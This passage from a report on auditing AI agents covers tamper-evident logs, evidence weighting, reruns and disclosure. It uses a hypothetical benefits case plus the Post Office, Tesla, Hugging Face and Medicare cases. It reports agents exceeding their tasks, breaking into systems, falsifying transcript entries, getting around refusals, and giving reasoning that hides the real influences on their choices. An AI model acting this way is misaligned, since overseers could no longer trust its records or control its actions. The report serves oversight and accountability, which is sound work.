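The auditor should start from a list of everyone whose payment stopped, not just from requests under the agents' own account. An agent may not appear under its own name if it uses the connector's password, or if it closes a file and so triggers an automatic suspension. The list will include suspensions that staff ordered by hand, which the auditor can remove once she finds the staff member's request.

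The "unknown" cell remains because the payment system has no record of which files the document agent read. A comparison with it therefore cannot show whether the agent opened the file of a claimant it had no reason to look at. The auditor would need the file store's access records for that. The payment system is independent of the agent but not of the agency, which runs both. A sample of claimants' bank statements would give her evidence from outside the agency, but only about whether the money arrived.

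### Evidence that would look the same either way

A document can be genuine, complete and well protected but still irrelevant to the claim being checked. An auditor can judge relevance by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds that the claim was true before considering the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

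To show that a supervisor approved this claimant's suspension before it happened, the agency produces its policy document, which requires supervisors to approve every suspension. The document would exist whether or not anyone followed it on Monday, so its ratio is close to 1. But it is good evidence that the agency had such a rule, and the lawyer can use it to show that a suspension without approval broke the agency's policy.

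The agency also has a certificate from its supplier stating that the agents passed a security test in March. If the test didn't cover approvals, the certificate would be the same whether or not the agents could suspend payments without approval. It would be more useful if the tester had tried to suspend payments without approval, using the agency's version and settings, and had failed every time. Even then, someone might have changed the settings between March and October.

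If the software records an approval click only when someone presses the button under the supervisor's login, the click is strong evidence that someone using that login approved something. What that person approved may be less clear, because the click might have covered a batch of fifty claims. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* gives the example of a rule that the user must have approved the particular recipient and attachment of an outgoing message. A log that shows only a confirmation does not establish what the confirmation covered, so it is not enough to show that the rule was followed.

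Whether the suspension was correct is a separate question. The caseworker received 400 recommendations a day, of which 99% were right. If she approved all the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, her approval has a likelihood ratio of 10 (1 ÷ 0.1), which raises the odds that a recommendation was right from 99:1 to 990:1. If she approved everything without looking, the ratio is 1 and her approval adds no evidence. The log would contain the same entry in both cases. An auditor could distinguish them by checking how often she refused a recommendation, or by slipping in some that are known to be wrong and stopping the system from acting on them.

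An agent that checks another agent's work can have the same weakness. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), two agents that run on the same substrate and confirm each other amount to one opinion. For example, if both use the same model and that model cannot read a certain employer's payslips, the second agent will probably agree with the first that a payslip is missing.

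The payment system's record is the most reliable of these sources, but its relevance depends on what the system checks. If it accepts suspensions with or without approval, an entry marked "accepted" has a ratio of 1. Suppose instead that it requires a valid approval for that claim, accepts every approved request, and, because of faults, accepts only one in 10,000 unapproved requests. The ratio is then 10,000. The agency could get much stronger evidence by making the payment system require a valid approval before it accepts a suspension.

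### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Requiring the strongest evidence for every action would be expensive and harm privacy. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* notes that better evidence usually means keeping more records for longer, and recommends protecting only the records that an audit depends on. For example, an agency that stored every file its agents opened would hold a second copy of its claimants' private information.

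The evidence required can instead depend on how much harm a wrong action would do and whether someone could undo it before the affected person suffers that harm, which may be much sooner than the deadline for an appeal. The table below is a synthesis of the arguments in this section, not an existing standard.

| Harm if the action is wrong | Can someone undo it in time? | Example | Evidence needed |
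|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Yes | An agent sorts a caseworker's queue | The agent's own log, with the name of the person who set the task; an occasional random sample |
| Minor | No | An agent sends an unnecessary reminder | The same, plus a copy of the message; regular random samples large enough to support a stated error rate |
| Serious | Yes | An agent suspends a payment due in three weeks | A record of every suspension, its approval and the earlier state of the claim; an automated check of all of them; a weekly two-way comparison with the payment system |
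| Serious | No | An agent stops a payment due tomorrow | All of the above, with a daily comparison, plus an approval for that specific claim, which the payment system checks before it acts and records itself |
| Severe and widespread | No | An agent opens circuit breakers on a power grid | An approved plan or specific approval that the equipment checks before it acts; a record from the equipment itself, with a copy outside the operator's control; continuous comparison, with an immediate alert for any mismatch |

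An organisation can sometimes reduce the evidence it needs by changing the action. If the benefits agency waited ten days before each suspension took effect and told the claimant at once, staff would have time to undo most mistakes. The claimant could also provide evidence from outside the agency, because she knows whether she sent the payslip.

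## Whether logs and recorded reasoning can be believed

Suppose the benefits agency sends the claimant's lawyer two documents. One is a log in which a supervisor approves the suspension at 10.09, three minutes before the payment stops. The other is the reasoning the document agent wrote before it acted, which mentions only a missing payslip.

The lawyer has three reasons to doubt the record. Someone may have changed the log after she complained. The software may have written a false entry. And the agent's reasoning, even if the agency copied it exactly, may not be the real reason the agent stopped the payment. Cryptography can expose later changes to the log, but not entries that were false when written or reasoning that is misleading.

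### A chain of three entries

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. A hash chain links the entries in a log by using each entry's hash to calculate the next. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, computes each hash from the previous hash, a running number and the contents of the entry.

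Suppose the agency's original log had three entries. The hashes here are invented, and much shorter than real ones.

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:05 document-agent recommends suspending claim C-20817 | 0000 | 5c1e |
| 2 | 10:09 supervisor-7 refuses the recommendation | 5c1e | a83b |
| 3 | 10:12 document-agent suspends claim C-20817 | a83b | 19f4 |

An administrator then changes "refuses" to "approves" in entry 2. The lawyer's expert recomputes every hash and finds that the new text gives 72d0, while the log still lists a83b. If the administrator has also replaced entry 2's hash with 72d0, the mismatch moves to entry 3, which still lists a83b as the previous hash. The expert would also detect the deletion of entry 2, because it would leave a gap in the numbering and the previous hash listed in entry 3 wouldn't match entry 1's hash. The checking program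 in *aiAuthZ* reports the first break it finds and its type.

The chain still misses three kinds of dishonesty:

- The administrator can rewrite everything after the change. If she puts 72d0 into entry 3 and recomputes its hash, entry 3 ends in, say, d60a, and every link fits again.
- She can cut off the end. Without entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, which shows a refused recommendation and no suspension.
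- The software may never record the event. If the agent stopped the payment through a connection that nobody logs, there was never an entry 3 to alter or delete.

An outsider who noted the hash 19f4 at 10.15 could detect both the rewriting and the cut, because the rewritten chain ends in d60a and the shortened one in a83b. The note would not reveal an event that the software never recorded.

### Signatures and outside copies

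Digital signatures make a log harder to rewrite. The signer uses a private key to sign an entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the entry hasn't changed since. An intruder who breaks into the log without the private key can't produce valid signatures for a new version. But the agency's own administrators may have the key, and could then rewrite the log and sign it again.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian et al.) grades how well a record is protected on a four-level scale. The right-hand column applies this scale to the altered approval.

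| Level | Protection | If an administrator changes "refuses" to "approves" |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Nobody can verify the entries | The change leaves no sign |
| 1: append-only | The system prevents deletion and reordering, but no cryptography binds the entries | Detection depends on the storage system's own controls |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry depends on the one before | The chain breaks, unless she recomputes the rest of it |
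| 3: signed | Someone outside can check a signature on each entry or batch | The signature fails, unless she can use the signing key |

Few agent systems reach the upper levels of the scale. Of the approaches Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two would expose tampering with their records. The scale also doesn't distinguish keys the agency controls from keys it doesn't. A signed log whose key sits on the agency's own server may protect the claimant less than a hash-chained log whose latest hash goes to an outside body every hour.

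The date the agency started signing also matters. If it signs October's log in November, after the lawyer's letter arrives, the signature protects the log only from then on. Nian and colleagues point out that someone could have altered an unprotected record before anyone signed it.

An outside body can hold evidence of the log without holding the log itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a proposal for recording what agents and their human overseers do, describes several ways to do this. A timestamping service can certify that a hash existed at a particular time. In Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, outsiders can check that entries are only ever added. If the agency published its latest hash in a similar log every hour, a log rewritten later would no longer match the published hash. But the lawyer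 still has to trust the agency when relying on a log that the agency runs itself, even an append-only one.

Hourly publication leaves time to rewrite an entry before its hash is published. The agent stopped the payment at 10.12, so if the agency next published a hash at 11.00, an administrator had 48 minutes to change the record. Publishing every minute would shorten that time. The operator of an outside log could also show one history to the agency and another to the lawyer, so independent observers need to compare what they receive.

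The lawyer may need to check one entry without seeing those of other claimants. The Merkle tree, a structure used in Certificate Transparency, makes this possible. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of a million, the agency would need to disclose only that entry and about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

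Privacy rules may require the agency to delete what a log contains about a claimant, even if nobody may alter the record. The chain in *aiAuthZ* covers a fingerprint (hash) of the sensitive text rather than the encrypted text itself, so the agency can make the text unrecoverable while the chain still shows that a decision took place and what it was. A hash of a very short text can still reveal it, because anyone can hash "approved" and "refused" and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

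### Events that nobody recorded

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for protecting agents' records, is designed to expose any change, deletion or reordering of the events it receives. It explicitly does not guarantee that the record is complete, since it can't protect events that never reach it.

A log that leaves out a forbidden action looks the same as one from a day when the action never happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves that signatures do not change this. The signed entries and the hash that an outside body holds are identical in both cases, so every check succeeds.

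An independent recorder can expose the omission. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of an agent's work. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. Twenty-eight planted cases are too few to establish how often an outside log would succeed in practice, but the hash chain's failure to flag omissions is what we would expect from the proof.

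The claimant can prove that an agent exceeded its authority with one authenticated record of a suspension and a complete list of the permissions the agency had granted. The agency needs more than a signed log to prove that its agents never exceeded their authority. It needs independent records in which any such action would have appeared.

### The cost of recording

Recording every action can add little delay, though organisations sometimes object that it would slow their agents down. The median delay of 8.3 milliseconds mentioned earlier comes from *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), which tested a program that signs its records and links them in a hash chain. Over 1,000 consecutive tool calls on a local installation, one call in 100 was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model commonly takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so a caseworker would not notice the difference.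 If the agency's agents made 200,000 payment changes a year, the median delay would add up to about 28 minutes.

Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or hashing among the steps they measured, so the true delay may be slightly longer. Hashing, at least, should add very little. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a different system for controlling agents' tool calls, lists 0.73 microseconds for its hash-chained record, less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

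False alarms could take more of the agency's time. Yuan and colleagues also tried 500 harmless tool calls, and their program wrongly flagged six, or 1.2%. At that rate, 200,000 changes would produce 2,400 false alarms, and at five minutes each staff would spend 200 hours a year on them. The rate could be very different in another organisation, because all six alarms came from one kind of database query that resembled a known attack. The alarms come from checking requests, so an agency that only wanted a record could keep one without stopping any harmless calls.

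Nian and colleagues acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. The program also doesn't capture calls that an agent makes by other routes. Its low overhead therefore removes one excuse for keeping no records, but is little evidence that the records are complete.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third worked for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and, unusually, how much of their evidence they could verify.

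The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received about 1.2 million entries, amounting to more than 70,000 messages and files, from a message board that the agents had used without permission. They also received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing the actions and unedited reasoning from one agent's run. They spoke in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

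OpenAI set the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach or how good the company's own investigation was. The researchers could ask for data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems.

#### Finding out what was missing

Until their third visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much of the activity these covered, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, but the researchers could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

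OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the researchers understood. The researchers drew another 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 of them. METR believes that agents in the set also wrote six of the others, although the researchers could not find the actions responsible. If those six are counted, there is one failure in 100, and the calculation used earlier for samples of suspensions supports a share of at least 95% for messages written by agents in the set. METR itself estimates that these agents produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. The transcripts capture a smaller share, a bit over 90%, because many have gaps.

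This is a good example of testing one record against another. If the researchers had accepted the 285 transcripts as complete, they would have missed most of the activity without knowing it. But because the test starts from messages on one board, it cannot reveal an agent that communicated only somewhere else. The researchers found some communication outside the board, though they think it was a small minority.

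The investigation covered events up to 13 July, but OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had gained access that would probably have let them edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the board much but cannot rule it out. If an outside body had held a hash of the board from 13 July, the researchers could have checked whether the older messages had changed during that week.

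#### False entries and missing times

According to METR, agents had falsified some entries in at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. The researchers discovered this only on their third visit, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, since their search also missed several cases they found in other ways. The false entries they noticed were small and obvious tests, and subtler ones would have been harder to find.

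These entries could be false without anyone at OpenAI altering a transcript, so a hash chain over the finished transcripts would have verified every one of them. A search that found nothing wrong with the remaining 93% doesn't show that they are reliable. An investigator who needs to rely on a particular entry should look for a trace of the same action in a system the agent could not control.

Log entries that nobody has falsified can still lack essential information, such as when each action happened. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test also overrepresented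 stretches with many known times. Such estimates are accurate enough to follow events over several days, but they might not be for the benefits claimant, whose case could depend on whether a supervisor approved the suspension three minutes before or three minutes after it happened.

#### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages.

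The researchers could check only part of the analysis agents' work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an analysis agent described plainly deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was deceptive.

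GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but says it might have missed a lie. This is the problem described earlier, in which two agents that share a model may also share its mistakes. Using another developer's model for part of the analysis would have reduced that risk, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

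#### What the public could read

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. Where it did so, OpenAI and METR tried to agree on how to describe what was missing. OpenAI also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100, so the published report paraphrases many of them. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what the report notes.

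OpenAI also gave comments beyond redactions, and METR changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR admits that it knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting decisions. It stands by its conclusions. Readers who cannot see the transcripts have to rely on METR's honesty and judgement on all these points, although the report gives them unusually good grounds for judging where the evidence is weak.

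### What written reasoning can show

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer or act. An investigator can learn more from this text than from the action itself. In the Hugging Face case, agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task, which their actions alone would not have shown. According to METR, the agents seemed to assume that whoever scored their work would look at their actions but not their reasoning, which may be one reason they wrote so openly.

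In the benefits agency's record, by contrast, the document agent's reasoning mentions only a missing payslip. The lawyer suspects that the claimant's nationality, which is also in the file, influenced the decision. She needs to know how strongly its absence from the recorded reasoning suggests that it had no influence.

Anthropic's researchers tested a similar question in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They proceeded roughly as follows:

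1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question and noted its answer.
2. They asked again with a hint that pointed to a particular option, such as a remark that a professor thought it was correct. They used six kinds of hint.
3. They picked out the cases in which the model switched to the option in the hint, which suggests that the hint had influenced it.
4. They checked whether the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

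Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Some hints presented the answer as information the model had obtained without authorisation. Claude acknowledged these 41% of the time and R1 19%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Suppose the lawyer thinks there is an even chance that nationality influenced the agent. If it did, and the agent mentions such influences roughly 25% of the time, based on these figures, there is a 75% chance that its reasoning won't mention nationality. If it did not, the reasoning will almost certainly not mention it. Finding no mention should therefore lower her estimate only from 50% to about 43% (0.75 ÷ 1.75). If the agent had written that the claimant's nationality counted against her, that would have been strong evidence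 that nationality influenced it.

The calculation uses a rate measured on quiz questions and on models that developers have since replaced, so the real figure for the benefits agent could be higher or lower. Omissions might be rarer in the work of agents, because a long task may force a model to write down more of its reasoning than a quiz question does. But the reasoning of newer models is not necessarily easier to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable, meaning that someone who reads it is less likely to detect a problem.

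The agency may not have the original reasoning, because developers often give customers a summary instead, which can omit a crucial remark. Even the full text can be unclear. METR had the unedited reasoning but still found excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context, and it marked phrases whose meaning its researchers were unsure of.

Asking the agent afterwards why it stopped the payment gives even weaker evidence. The model cannot access its earlier reasoning unless someone saved it and supplies it again. Otherwise, it produces a new explanation from whatever records it receives. If the log gives "payslip missing" as the reason, the model will probably repeat it, and the agency will appear to have a second source when the log is its only one.

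### Running the agent again

The lawyer could ask the agency to give the document agent the same file again and see what it does. With an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, this is often an excellent test. With an agent built on a language model, the second run may differ from the first for several reasons:

- The software usually chooses each word partly at random from those that the model rates as likely.
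- Even when someone turns this randomness off, small differences in how the computers group and carry out their calculations can change a word, and one changed word can change everything after it.
- The supplier may have updated the model, its instructions or its tools since Monday.
- The file may have changed. If the claimant has since sent her payslip again, the agent will find it this time.

Small differences accumulate over a long task. An agent with a 95% chance of repeating each step, given that it has repeated all the earlier ones, will reproduce a 20-step sequence only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Sometimes nobody can run the model. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so METR could not question it.

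The agency can make a rerun match the original more closely by saving the exact version of the model, its settings, its full instructions and everything its tools returned. During the rerun, the agent should receive the saved tool results and have no connection to the live payment system, because otherwise the test might stop another payment.

Even a faithful rerun doesn't show the lawyer why the agent suspended the claim on Monday. If the agent suspends it in 90 of 100 reruns, she learns that it tends to suspend claims like this one. The ten reruns in which it did nothing are no reason to doubt the payment system's record that the money stopped.

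Reruns are more useful for testing whether a factor missing from the agent's written reasoning affects its decisions. The agency could run the claimant's file 200 times unchanged and 200 times with only the nationality changed. If the agent suspended the claim in 120 of the first group and 60 of the second, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The lawyer would then have good evidence that nationality affects how this agent treats her client's file. She still couldn't prove that nationality decided the outcome on Monday, because the agent might have suspended the claim anyway.

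### What each record can support

The table below shows how far the lawyer can rely on each kind of record by itself, assuming the software that produced it was working properly.

| Record | What it can support alone | What needs a second source |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log, without protection | What the agent's software reported, if nobody has edited it | That the action took place: the record of the system that received the request |
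| A hash-chained log whose latest hash an outside body holds | That the entries existed by a certain time and have not changed since | That the entries are true and none are missing: a record that the agent and its operator do not write |
| A signed approval | That someone with access to the key signed this text | That the supervisor herself signed it and had looked at the file: sign-in and viewing records, or her own account |
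| The payment system's record | That the payment stopped, when, and through which account | That a person authorised it: a delegation record and an approval |
| The agent's written reasoning | That the model produced this text, if the copy is authentic | That the reasons it gives were the ones that mattered: reruns with one detail changed |
| Reruns | How the agent tends to act in the conditions of the test | What it did on Monday: a record made at the time |

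Whether a record is enough by itself also depends on who wants to rely on it. If the agency produces an unprotected log in which the supervisor approves the suspension, the lawyer has good reason to ask for another source, because the agency benefits from that entry and could have added it later. If the same log shows that the supervisor refused, the lawyer can reasonably rely on it without another source, because the agency had no motive to invent a refusal and is best placed to show that the entry is a mistake.

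## When one party holds the evidence

The claimant's lawyer can compare the benefits agency's records only if the agency hands them over. The agency holds the supervisors' approvals, the payment history and the list of what each account may do, while the supplier holds the agents' settings. A claimant without a lawyer may not know these records exist. If she did ask for them, the agency could refuse or send her 5,000 pages of log entries. Even if she found the right page, she would need an expert to explain what "connector-prod" was and why it could stop her payment.

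A record can be complete, signed and accurate without helping the person it concerns. In Britain's Post Office scandal, people went to prison while the Post Office and its supplier held records that could have helped clear them.

### The Post Office prosecutions

Horizon is a non-AI accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The computer company Fujitsu ran it. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who managed most branches, had to make good any shortfall between the cash they held and the total Horizon calculated. Hundreds of them were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting, usually by the Post Office itself.

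Sub-postmasters could see their own branch's figures and print reports, but Fujitsu held the detailed transaction data and its engineers' notes on known faults. Many sub-postmasters later testified that when they reported unexplained losses, Post Office staff told them nobody else had the problem, and anyone who believed that would have had no reason to ask for a list of known errors.

The sub-postmasters' position improved when about 550 of them sued together and could pay for an expert. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing Fujitsu's log of known errors, but the expert eventually examined it along with thousands of other fault records. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave the Horizon Issues judgment in *Bates v Post Office*. He found that errors in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version was not remotely robust. He also found that Fujitsu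 staff could change a branch's data from elsewhere without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

The finding on remote access undermined the prosecutions separately from the finding on errors, because if someone at Fujitsu could alter a branch's accounts, an entry in them did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it. The caseworker whose login an agent uses has the same problem, since an entry under her name may be the agent's. She does at least know that the agent exists.

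In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it in *Hamilton v Post Office*. It concluded that the Post Office had failed to investigate properly, or to disclose what it knew, in cases where Horizon's reliability was essential to the prosecution. The court upheld the other three convictions because it considered that they did not depend on Horizon's figures. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that more than 100 appeals had succeeded before the government introduced legislation in May 2024 to overturn about 900 convictions at once.

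Compensation has taken longer. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In the same announcement, the department promised an independent review for postmasters whom a scheme has refused a fixed sum because they had too little evidence. People who could not get the records when the Post Office accused them can still be refused a payment because they don't have them.

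Users of an earlier Post Office program, Capture, have even less evidence. In 2024, forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had also caused shortfalls. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that nobody can expect its users to have kept documents for over 25 years. Campaigners know of 29 people the Post Office prosecuted over Capture, and no court had overturned any of those convictions when Flinders wrote.

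### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made the sub-postmasters' task harder. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a document produced by a computer had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the Law Commission's recommendation. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it may not have been. If someone does, the burden returns to the party relying on the computer.

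A defendant can rebut the presumption in theory, but according to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, she is unlikely to get the evidence she needs without access to the system. A court could order the other side to disclose that evidence, but the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) reports that courts often refuse such orders when computer evidence is in dispute. She may therefore need evidence of a fault to obtain the records that would prove it.

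The presumption that a computer was working properly can be less reliable in prosecutions than it is in general, because prosecutors don't choose cases at random. Suppose that in one year an accounting system works properly in 9,990 of 10,000 branches, and a fault creates a false shortfall in each of the other ten. If dishonesty causes real shortfalls in 20 other branches, the fault accounts for a third of the 30 shortfalls. So although the presumption is right about 99.9% of branches, it is wrong about a third of those that might face prosecution.

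The presumption also fits AI systems badly. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* calls both section 69 and its replacement outdated, because the criminal justice system now uses software whose outputs are probabilities. If the supplier of the benefits agents promised 98% accuracy, a court could accept that the software was "working correctly" without knowing whether it read this payslip correctly.

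Peers have tried to reverse the burden through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, which the House of Lords debated on 10 March 2026. It would have allowed a criminal court to admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The amendment's sponsor, Baroness Chakrabarti, withdrew it after discussions with the minister, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Arbuthnot said he had the impression that the minister preferred to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He accepted that this might be right, but complained that it left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place for now. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of work to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial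 legal presumption on computer evidence*.

The government worries about how a change would affect routine cases, because prosecutors use computer evidence for large numbers of driving offences and in many fraud and sexual offence trials. But Lord Arbuthnot read out parts of a letter in which the minister described stricter rules in other countries: France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory process for authentication. Lord Arbuthnot observed that criminal courts in those countries were still functioning.

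Even the withdrawn amendment might not have protected everyone, because it would have admitted any evidence that nobody challenged, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty. An older case suggests similar caution about section 69, the stricter rule. In 1998, while that section was still in force, a court convicted Patricia Owen, who used the Capture program, of stealing £6,000. The Court of Appeal has yet to decide whether her conviction is safe, but section 69 did not bring the program's possible faults to light at the time. A rule about the burden of proof works only alongside a duty to disclose known faults, even if the defendant doesn't know to ask about them.

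The government's proposed scope would also cause disputes over evidence from agents. It would cover evidence that software, including AI, generates, but exclude what a device merely captures, such as a text message or a breathalyser reading. The benefits agency's log contains both kinds, and a single line may combine a supervisor's click, which the software captured, with "proof of income missing", a conclusion the agent generated.

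### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The accuser held Horizon's records, but in *Benavides v. Tesla* the defendant held the records and the plaintiffs lacked them. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports that the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

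McGee could describe what he had done, but only the car's data could show what Autopilot had detected. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a data file within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy, and that Tesla told the plaintiffs it did not have the data. Their lawyers obtained the car's Autopilot computer and hired a hacker, who recovered the data from it and found signs that a copy had gone to Tesla. Tesla later located the file on its servers and denied having hidden it deliberately.

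The plaintiffs got the data because the computer had survived for years, deleted data can sometimes remain on a chip, and they could pay someone with an unusual skill. When an online agent stops a claimant's payment, every computer involved belongs to the agency or its suppliers. If they delete a record, the claimant has no chip to give an expert.

The plaintiffs used the recovered data to show the jury what the car had detected before the impact. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against it, according to iFeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Juries do not explain their verdicts, so nobody knows how much the data influenced this one. The data could not settle who was to blame, because a car that detects an obstacle and fails to stop may have a defect, a driver who is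 overriding it, or both.

The verdict is not final. A federal judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In September, the plaintiffs told that court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Autopilot was defective and that the driver had been misled about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla replied in November that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

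### The Medicare statistics portal

When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website in 2026, the affected agency didn't know there was anything to investigate. OpenAI had asked the agent, in an internal test, to research public spending on medicines. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), the agent obtained public and non-public data from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The defence minister, Richard Marles, quoted in the Cyprus Mail, said the portal held only aggregated figures and no patient histories.

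Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering "billions" of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

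OpenAI therefore took about eight weeks to find the activity and another four to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". The other party can lose its own evidence during such a delay. If a website keeps access records for 60 days and the warning comes after 83 days, its owner has to rely on whatever evidence the company that ran the agent chooses to provide.

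The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the incident on 23 September and said an agent had found a way around repeated refusals. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that archived copies of the site suggested it might have directed any visitor to the data, in which case the agent had nothing to get around. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was still unclear whether the event was a hack in the normal sense. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. OpenAI would not add to its earlier statement, and Services Australia did not respond.

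Later documents make the innocent explanation less likely. In an email, OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had found a security vulnerability, read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. Martin had suggested that any files written there might be charts the site produced automatically, which is hard to reconcile with a test file. By 15 September, the agency's own cybersecurity team had confirmed that a vulnerability existed. But the email is OpenAI's summary of a record that others cannot check, and the agent may not have used the vulnerability that the agency confirmed. The best test would be to compare OpenAI's record of the agent's actions with the server's records for the same hour, which would require OpenAI and the agency to let one examiner see both.

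Outsiders made some progress using public records. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used records from a web-scanning service to identify similar agents probing other sites in May and June, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Marles described the interactions with the institute's site as "entirely normal". According to the later timeline, the agent had tried to get non-public data from the institute and failed. Both accounts may be literally true if the agent obtained only public information, but the minister's description did not mention the attempt.

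### The case against keeping and sharing everything

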